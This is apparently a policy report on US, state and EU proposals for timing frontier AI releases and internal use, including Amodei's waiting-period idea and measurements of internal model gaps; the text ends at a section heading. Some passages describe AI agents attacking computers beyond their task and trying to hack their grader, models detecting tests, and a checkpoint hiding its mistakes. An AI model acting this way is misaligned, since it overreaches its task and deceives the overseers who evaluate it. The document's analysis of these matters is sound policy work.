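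*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's blueprint for a federal law, criticizes the administration for "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The claim about unspecified criteria is well supported, since the government gave Anthropic no written reasons in June and kept its framework private afterwards. "Regularly" is harder to verify. The two June cases are well documented, but a company that quietly agrees to wait two weeks may never disclose it, so the number of holds could be higher.

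Anthropic is drafting one possible set of specified criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their scale would rate the severity of a jailbreak with four scores: how much the technique adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score near the bottom on the first measure. A government could publish a threshold on such a scale while keeping the details of any particular jailbreak secret.

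On 29 September, leading AI executives signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) lists it among the month's voluntary measures, alongside OpenAI's decision to pause training of its most capable models. By early December, the White House's new AI task force, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but this requirement does not restrict when they release models.

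### What the federal proposals would change

Lau and colleagues report that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. But by 4 December Congress had three serious proposals before it, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

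The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, is a licensing bill under which developers would need approval from officials before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' work, would take part in the evaluation. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as putting the administration's current practice into statute. The important change is that a developer would have to wait for approval, whereas in June 2026 it could release a model unless officials stepped in.

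The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models against the government's safety standards before both internal and external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft also contains the closest provision to a pace rule in any of the three. CAISI could require each company to state and keep to a limit on how fast its models improve, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which, Hashim and colleagues point out, would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Suppose CAISI held a company to 10 points a year on Epoch AI's index, against the recent rate of 14. The company could still release models every week, or once a year, as long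 as they improved no faster than that. In the earlier arithmetic of release calendars, CAISI would limit g, which a release calendar does not, and the developer would choose the interval T. However, the limit would rely on a capability measure whose margin of error can exceed a few months' progress.

Most of SAFE would take effect after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the growth limits could not begin until autumn 2028. At 14 points a year, the best public model would gain 21 points in those 18 months, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

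The FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan, would require the least of developers. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers, backed by a government power to block dangerous models. Its history shows how quickly opinion in Washington changed. A June draft called the Great American AI Act would have overridden all state rules on developing AI. The first FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, narrowed this to three functions, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

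Anthropic's draft bill, which it had been circulating in Congress and *Politico* published on 16 October, starts from the opposite presumption to MONITOR's. The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's spokesperson stressed other parts of the draft to AFP in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026): mandatory testing of the most powerful models, public findings, independent evaluation and a strong security programme. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. That seems right if the comparison is with June 2026, when one letter stopped Fable 5 the same evening. Anthropic said then that government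 should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair statutory process. Its draft provides that process, but officials could rarely meet the test before the harm was close.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, then require federal approval for each deployment. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) writes that the bill is unlikely to pass.

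| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What it says about timing |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, by withholding approval | No release before approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary | Tests before internal and external use; limits on growth in capability possible; most duties start after 18 months |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government, for dangerous models | Release may go ahead unless the government blocks it |
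| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court, if the government proves imminent catastrophic risk | Release may go ahead unless the court agrees to block it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The new department | Development pause until rules exist, then approval before deployment |

Other measures would give officials the means to slow development without setting dates. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how much AI systems contribute to the research behind their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Officials would need something like both measures to enforce a growth limit.

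### Deadlines, appeals and penalties

Decision deadlines and appeals determine whether a company waits three weeks or a year for a licence, but they get less attention than the power to block a release. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills by who tests, who can stop a release and what happens to state laws, and do not discuss deadlines or appeals. Drug regulators have worked with review deadlines for decades. The AI proposals that address deadlines differ sharply.

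In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a federal blueprint under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

Segreto's seven companies released a flagship model every eight days on average in the first half of 2026. If each evaluation took 30 days, CAISI would have nearly four under way at any time, each needing its own team. With only two teams, it would finish about half the models, and the rest would be released untested or half-tested. Under a licensing law without a deadline, the same two teams would face a queue growing by nearly two models a month. Companies would presumably respond by submitting fewer, larger updates.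 A shortage of evaluators could therefore limit releases as a cap would, even though nobody had set one.

Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the request on a fast schedule, but it would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To extend the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the losing side could appeal in the normal way. Under this rule, the Fable 5 order would have lapsed at 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court by then.

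ARI's version differs from Anthropic's draft in who bears the risk while judges deliberate. ARI would keep the model offline during that time, so the company would bear the loss if the order turned out to be mistaken. Anthropic would leave the model available, which would expose the public to harm if it should have been taken down sooner. ARI's version seems the better fit for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

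Current export law gives a company much less recourse. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute controlling exports of commercial technology, exempts decisions made under it from the judicial review that normally applies to federal agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it can't simply ask a judge whether the officials had good enough evidence. The act also allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, which helps explain why Anthropic complied within hours while calling the order a misunderstanding.

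Penalties in the new proposals vary widely. The Sanders–Casar bill allows up to 20 years in prison in some cases. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), SAFE would bring civil penalties and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The June draft set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. A flat fine of that size does little to hold back a release. A company that expected to earn more than $1 million from launching a week early could pay the fine and still profit, unless each day or each customer counted as a separate violation.

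### Timing duties in state and European law

Several existing laws already impose deadlines on developers while Congress debates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Besides the release reports and internal-use summaries described earlier, both laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

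In Europe the first deadline can come much earlier, while the model is still being trained and months before any customer sees it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, a detailed safety report is due by the time the model goes on the market.

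| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice of a new model | Public report at or before release | Public report at or before release | Within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold |
| Regular reports on internal use | Risk summary, normally every three months | Risk summary, normally every three months | No equivalent fixed schedule |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
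| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has also passed a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

None of these four laws sets a minimum interval between releases or makes a developer wait a fixed time after filing. A company in California can publish its report and release the model at the same time, then do the same with another model a week later. The deadlines in these laws limit how long a company may take to report to the authorities. The EU comes closest to having power over release dates. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order is a release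 hold that depends on the model's risks and has no preset length, and the developer can challenge it in the EU's courts.

The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. SB 53 counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so one maximum fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. A European fine can reach 3 per cent, so the maximum grows with the company. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will matter well beyond the state. That is more likely now that the main federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

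States can also go to court. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida won, one state judge's order could delay a model everywhere.

### Discretion and its critics

The best argument for letting officials act case by case is speed. The Fable order took effect on arrival. No legislature could have written a rule about that jailbreak in time, and a rule written a year earlier would probably have addressed the wrong danger. Developers also know exactly what they need to do to pass a published test, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

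Officials may also know things they can't publish. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign group was already using a jailbreak, and a full public explanation would teach others the technique. This is a good reason to keep evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from the developer, the only party that can repair the model. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence at first and had to work out for itself which report the order was based on. Secrecy doesn't rule out an appeal either, because judges can examine secret evidence in private.

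Critics worry most about favouritism. When the administration issued the order, it was in what Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) called a "bitter four-month standoff" with Anthropic. OpenAI received a request rather than an order that same month. The difference doesn't prove bias, because Fable 5 was already available to customers and GPT-5.6 was not, and officials may need only to ask to delay an unreleased model. But without published criteria, outsiders can't rule bias out, and Anthropic could not show that it had met the same standard as its rivals. The original report came from Amazon, which sells access to Claude and builds competing models. Whatever Amazon's motives, a system that acts on private reports gives every company a reason to look for flaws in its rivals' products just after launch.

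Uncertainty affects even companies that the government never contacts. Axios called the situation an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Steptoe advised law firms not to depend on a single AI tool for anything critical, and noted that global firms might one day have to sort their staff's access by citizenship. A hospital or bank that avoids depending on a single tool has to pay for two systems and test both. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps. Companies that can't predict holds may release a weaker model or none at all, and a list of government actions would not show either effect.

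The free-speech objection predates AI. American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules requiring official permission to speak or publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, that the censor bears the burden of proof, and that the court must rule promptly. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein used this line of cases to challenge export controls on encryption software. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the controls were an unlawful restraint on publishing source code, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

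A frontier model would not necessarily get the same protection. Bernstein wanted to publish code that other scientists could read, while model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning, and an app is a service. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The government would also argue that it is regulating what a model can do to a power grid, not what the model says. Developers who publish weights openly probably have the strongest claim, but their releases are also the ones that a later order cannot undo.

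If courts did apply *Freedman*, a law's chances of surviving would depend heavily on its design. ARI's emergency order comes close to what the Court required of film censors, because it is limited to 72 hours and requires the government to seek any extension. The Fable order had no time limit and left Anthropic to negotiate an end to it. A licensing law like MONITOR would be easier to defend if it set a short deadline for each decision and required the regulator to go to court to refuse a license.

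## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. None of the bills before Congress in early December would set any fixed wait of this kind.

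### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei wrote in his September essay that slowing AI made little sense when campaigners first proposed it in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger models. He now thinks extra time would be useful because current models go wrong in ways researchers can study.

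Two developments persuaded Amodei. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

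He hoped that slowing down would give developers "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, making models pursue the goals their developers intend, before models reach critical levels of capability. In the essay, he called for limits on the rate of progress but did not put a number on them. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

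Amodei (2026) gave the numbers in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether because authoritarian states might then build it first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at frontier companies. He also wants Congress to limit how quickly AI can be used to improve AI, and to hold back models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities.

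The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and the successor builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. Companies have not reached that point, but they have used models for years to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. Amodei's rule is based on the model's age, so engineers could give any research task to a model that had finished its wait. A law that listed the permitted tasks would have to allow some ordinary engineering work and forbid the rest.

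### What each measure stops

Amodei announced several other delays at Anthropic in the same essay, and they restrict quite different things.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves free | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed legal wait | Using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones | Sale of the model, other uses of it, research with older models | After 60 to 90 days, or later if an agency lengthens the period |
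| Anthropic's trial wait | Using any model that advances the frontier for research on future models' capabilities | Safety and security work with the model, research with older models | After 14 days |
| Pretraining delay | The start of the next model's pretraining | All research with existing models | January 2027 at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment |
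| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Internal use | When Anthropic's misuse classifiers are good enough |

Only the two waits are pace rules in the strict sense, because they end on a date. The release pause ends when a safeguard works. The pretraining delay lasts at least from November to January, and a condition must also be met before it ends.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, conflated the last two measures and described the six weeks as a release delay. Amodei's six weeks apply to pretraining, and he gave no length for the release pause. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

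Anthropic delayed pretraining to gain time to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. The transfers may matter more than the six-week delay because the staff who moved are no longer speeding up capability research.

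OpenAI's position is less clear. Lau and colleagues list a September pause in addition to the one Altman described in July, but their account is second-hand, and the length and terms of the September pause remain unconfirmed. A pause in training would resemble Anthropic's pretraining delay more than its 14-day wait, because it would stop OpenAI from making a new model but still let it use its finished models for research.

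During the 14-day wait, Anthropic's alignment and security teams can work with a stronger model than their colleagues in capability research, which may be a useful side effect. But the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart. If an engineer uses the new model to repair the software that runs training jobs, the repair helps the safety team's experiments and the next frontier model equally.

### A clock inside the loop

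A waiting period can directly slow a company's internal progress, because the delayed model is one of the tools the company would use to develop better ones. A schedule for public releases has little effect on that progress, except through its effect on revenue.

A waiting period slows development more when the new model is much better at research than the old one, since research continues with the old model during the wait. Suppose each new generation takes 12 units of research. A company does 2 units a month with model A, and would do 3 with model B and 4 with model C. It starts work on B in month 0.

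| | No wait | Two-month wait, research continues on the previous model | Two-month wait, all research stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| B finished | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| C finished | Month 10 | Month 10.7 | Month 12 |
| D finished | Month 13 | Month 14.2 | Month 17 |

In the middle column, the company works with A for the two months after finishing B and completes 4 of the 12 units. It then completes the other 8 with B in 2.7 months. After finishing C, it waits another two months, working with B in the meantime. The waits total four months, but D is only 1.2 months late. A two-month delay to public releases would not have made D late at all.

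Each wait of w months delays the company's research by w × (1 − v/u) months, where v is the speed of research with the old model and u is the speed with the new one. This holds as long as the wait ends before the next model is finished. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the delay is half the wait. If it increases the speed by a tenth, the delay is an eleventh of the wait.

In November METR, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, found that AI help was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). At that rate, even a company that gave up all AI help for 14 days would lose about seven days of progress. Anthropic will lose less because it can still use its previous model.

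The wait has more effect once models improve quickly. Suppose research speed grows in proportion to the strength of the model in use, and every improvement, however small, must wait w months. Without the wait, speed would grow exponentially at rate k. With it, researchers always work with a model from w months ago. If speed is growing at rate r, that model is e^(−rw) times as strong as the newest one, so the growth rate settles where r = k × e^(−rw).

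If research speed would otherwise double every six months, a two-month wait lengthens the doubling time to 7.3 months. If it would otherwise double every month, the same wait lengthens the doubling time to two months, halving the growth rate. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to prevent a runaway reaction. The comparison fits because the rule slows a fast feedback loop much more than a slow one.

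### How much time the wait would buy

Two groups have tested the proposal with a much more detailed model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains a simulation of takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's own results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the group's latest takeoff model.

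| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The figures are closer than they look, because most of the difference comes from the milestone each one uses. Full automation of AI research comes first, and by then the rule has delayed only a few improvements. By the later milestones, more waits have accumulated and research is moving faster, so each day of waiting means more lost progress. The effect of the 14-day rule therefore rises from two weeks to four weeks and then to 37 days. Gould and Bostock's 126 days, a little over four months, also falls within Lifland's range for white-collar work.

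This agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right, because both sets come from the same family of models. If the AI Futures Project has misjudged how much a slightly better AI model speeds up research, both sets are wrong in the same direction. Lifland describes his figures as medians from wide distributions with high uncertainty.

He also makes two assumptions that favour the rule. The first is that it starts in January 2027, which Congress is very unlikely to manage. The second is that it covers every incremental improvement, but Amodei's rule applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could use smaller improvements immediately, which would shorten the delay.

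Gould and Bostock attribute the modest result to the fallback model being only slightly behind the new one. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a model falls 2.3 points behind in 60 days and about half a point behind in 14 days. Half a point is far smaller than the margin of error on a single model's score.

The pretraining delay has even less effect in the AI Futures Project's simulation, where six weeks without pretraining push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use whatever the company has learned since November. Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because starting a run late can make a company lose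 ground to its competitors while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous model.

### Filing a fingerprint of the weights

Amodei's 14 days begin "after training", which is unclear when staff can use early checkpoints while training continues. Nineteen days before his essay, Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposed a design that deals with this problem.

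Under Wang's rule, the developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wants to use. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. The auditor therefore has a dated record of exactly which model the developer filed, without holding a copy that someone could steal. For a set number of days after the filing, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Wang suggests starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, since more capable models have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or when one works for a very long time.

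The developer may keep training the checkpoint during the wait. If it files a new checkpoint every 10 days and the wait is 30 days, then after the first month it can work without interruption, but the newest checkpoint it can use will always be 30 to 40 days old.

Wang considered blocking further training as well, but decided against it because developers would take fewer checkpoints for testing if each one halted training. Research on training methods would also continue during the halt, so the next run would make a larger jump. Anthropic's pretraining delay also risks a larger jump, although its main purpose is to protect and align the next model.

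The rule applies to a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. As with a cap on major releases, this comparison stops a developer from avoiding the rule through a series of small improvements. Wang adds a minimum level of capability, so that the rule doesn't cover harmless small models, and a penalty for developers who wrongly say that a model falls outside the rule. Somebody still has to define "substantially", which is as hard here as for a major release.

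In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for one incident. The body that sets the standards would then confirm or revoke the permission within a set time. Wang's example is a harmful model that is already causing damage when its developer has just trained a patched version that could counter it.

The exception would not cover ordinary repairs, which are likely to be a more common problem. Suppose testers find on day 25 of a 30-day wait that a checkpoint hides its mistakes. Retraining it for an afternoon would change the weights and the hash, so the developer would have to wait another 30 days. A developer in a hurry might instead keep the flawed version and promise to watch it closely. Wang lists an alternative that would avoid this by counting the wait from any earlier checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one in use. Small repairs would then go through quickly,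 but the auditor would have to decide what counts as similar enough.

Her rule would bar all internal use of a new model except safety testing, whereas Amodei's would let staff use it from the first day for everyday coding that did not serve capability research. Her broader ban would also protect systems outside research, such as the accounts department's software, where a badly aligned model can do damage too, and auditors would not have to sort capability research from other work. But safety researchers would lose the new model as an assistant during the wait, and testers would lose the chance to learn from its ordinary use, which taught Anthropic about Mythos Preview.

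### Whether 14 days, or even 90, is enough

The angriest response to the November essay came from the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, or "less than three months". He had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving towards a canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h, but after reading the November essay he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

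His calculation is generous to Anthropic, as he says, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. In the example above, that assumption raised the delay from 1.2 months to four. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of Häggström's 84, although the two calculations don't end at exactly the same point.

Gould and Bostock also compare the result with Amodei's aim of an extra year or two. A 60-day wait adds about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, an extra year would require a wait of about 174 days. The true figure is probably higher, since each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay in their 14-day case but only 2.1 in their 60-day case. The AI Futures Project has previously suggested using only models at least nine months old for AI research, which is closer to the scale of Amodei's goal than his own proposal is.

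Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that may grow longer, and his proposed law would let an agency increase the 60 to 90 days substantially. The waiting period is only one of his five principles. A power to block training until safeguards catch up could add far more time, or none. Lifland considers the trial worthwhile partly as practice. Anthropic will learn which staff need exceptions and where safety research is hard to separate from capability research, and Congress would benefit from that experience before it writes a longer wait into law.

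Lifland doubts that even a much longer wait would be enough without an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also questions Amodei's premise that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. People who accept that premise can reasonably see 60 to 90 days as time for another round of testing, but the difference between 14 and 90 days will seem unimportant to anyone who rejects it and thinks years are needed.

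### Waiting while others do not

A company that waits alone gives its competitors an advantage. A Reuters report in The Straits Times links the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 with investors' desire for new models quickly. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, and its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day. Investors therefore did not seem alarmed by the 14-day wait, but one morning's share price is weak evidence of how they would react to a longer one.

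Häggström rejects the excuse, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. His argument is strongest if Anthropic's own research is what brings the danger closer. It is weaker if another company would reach the same point a few weeks later with worse safeguards, which is how Amodei justifies staying at the frontier.

A federal law would remove most of the disadvantage a company would face against American competitors, but not against Chinese ones. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies adopted the 60-day wait and it delayed them by Gould and Bostock's 126 days, they would lose between a third and two-thirds of that lead by the time they reached superintelligence. Chinese companies that learn from American releases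 would also slow down somewhat, which would reduce the loss.

Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to restrain China, including tighter controls on chip exports, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That is a fair defence of a 60-day wait, but it gets harder to make as the wait approaches the length needed to gain an extra year. The agency that Amodei wants to set the period would have to make that trade-off repeatedly.

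### A date or a test

Nobody has derived the 60-day figure from anything, and Amodei gives only a rough range, "perhaps 60 to 90 days". A fixed period is also the same for a developer with excellent safeguards as for one with none. The obvious alternative is a wait that ends when the model passes its tests.

Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power but more enthusiastic about blocking training and deployment until the matching safeguards exist, because that gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company that solved a safety problem early could move on early, whereas under a fixed 60-day wait it would gain nothing by hurrying and might do only what the law required.

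Lifland objects that the tests are not good enough to rely on for this. Given the state of the science, he expects officials and companies to disagree about whether a model is safe, with no reliable way to settle it. A company under commercial pressure would also choose the quickest test it could defend. A fixed wait of two months would have removed the time pressure on the team that examined Mythos Preview. Compliance would also have been much easier to check, at least once everyone agreed on the starting date. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and a co-author who posts as romeo rate a cap on the computing power used for capability research as about as good as a wait or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

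A wait can also have a condition attached. Wang's design sets a minimum number of days, and a legislator could add that the model must also pass its tests before the wait ends. The minimum protects against tests that are too quick, while the test requirement prevents a dangerous model from being used just because enough days have passed. However, developers would no longer know in advance when the wait will end, which is the main attraction of a fixed wait. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would add a different condition, that the model be publicly available for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor.

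## Stronger models kept inside companies while releases wait

The main objection to limiting only public releases is that companies can keep training better models and using them in-house while everyone else waits. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. People in and around the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or stop training new ones.

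### Measuring the internal–public gap

An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with a research version of Claude that customers cannot use. The result shows that a gap exists between released and unreleased models, but not how large it is. Measuring the gap requires test scores for unreleased models, which normally only the developer has.

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team, with the combined hours of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also studied the company's figures on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and took no payment.

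METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic adds internal tests, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of this acceleration. If that is right, AI help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

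In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Jacob Brinton used a chart from METR's report to compare the best Claude model inside the company with the best one on sale, day by day from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 AECI points, with estimates ranging from 4.5 to 5.4. The highest estimate accounts for the weeks when Fable 5 was offline.

As a rule of thumb, five points on Epoch's index roughly double the length of task a model can complete. If AECI points are about the same size, Anthropic's staff had, on an average day, a model that could complete tasks about twice as long as the best public Claude could. Converting points into months also depends on how fast the models improve. The table assumes that Anthropic's earlier pace was close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for public models.

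| Assumed pace | Points a year | A 5-point gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rate for public models | 14 | 4.3 |
| 1.4 times that rate | 20 | 3.1 |
| 1.9 times that rate | 27 | 2.3 |

The middle row uses the acceleration METR found when it included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A gap of two to four months also fits the one well-documented case, the fifteen weeks between the first internal use of a Mythos-class model and the launch of Fable 5.

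Brinton's average probably understates the gap in one respect, because the chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, and a smaller group will often have had it earlier. The gap also varies by subject. Fable 5's safeguards block much of the cybersecurity work that selected partners can do with Mythos 5, though the underlying model is the same. But a customer who could switch to another company's model would sometimes have been less than five points behind Anthropic's staff.

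Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. No comparable public measurement exists for OpenAI or Google.

Faster progress widens the gap in points between internal and released models even if the delay in months stays the same. A three-month delay means a gap of 3.5 points if models improve by 14 points a year, and 6.7 points if they improve 1.9 times as fast. Patel expects the delay itself to grow too, because a public launch takes work that doesn't help research, such as building classifiers, designing an interface, preparing secure versions for cloud partners and training the model to make slides. A company that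 thinks it's close to superintelligence would rather spend that effort on its next model, and it may fear a political backlash if each release threatens more jobs.

Competition encourages companies to release models, since they need customers' money to pay for computing power, and so far it has kept releases frequent. But Brinton's figures stop in September, two months before Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause general release of new frontier models. At the rates above, the gap grows by one to two points a month during such a pause.

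### Two companies' incidents

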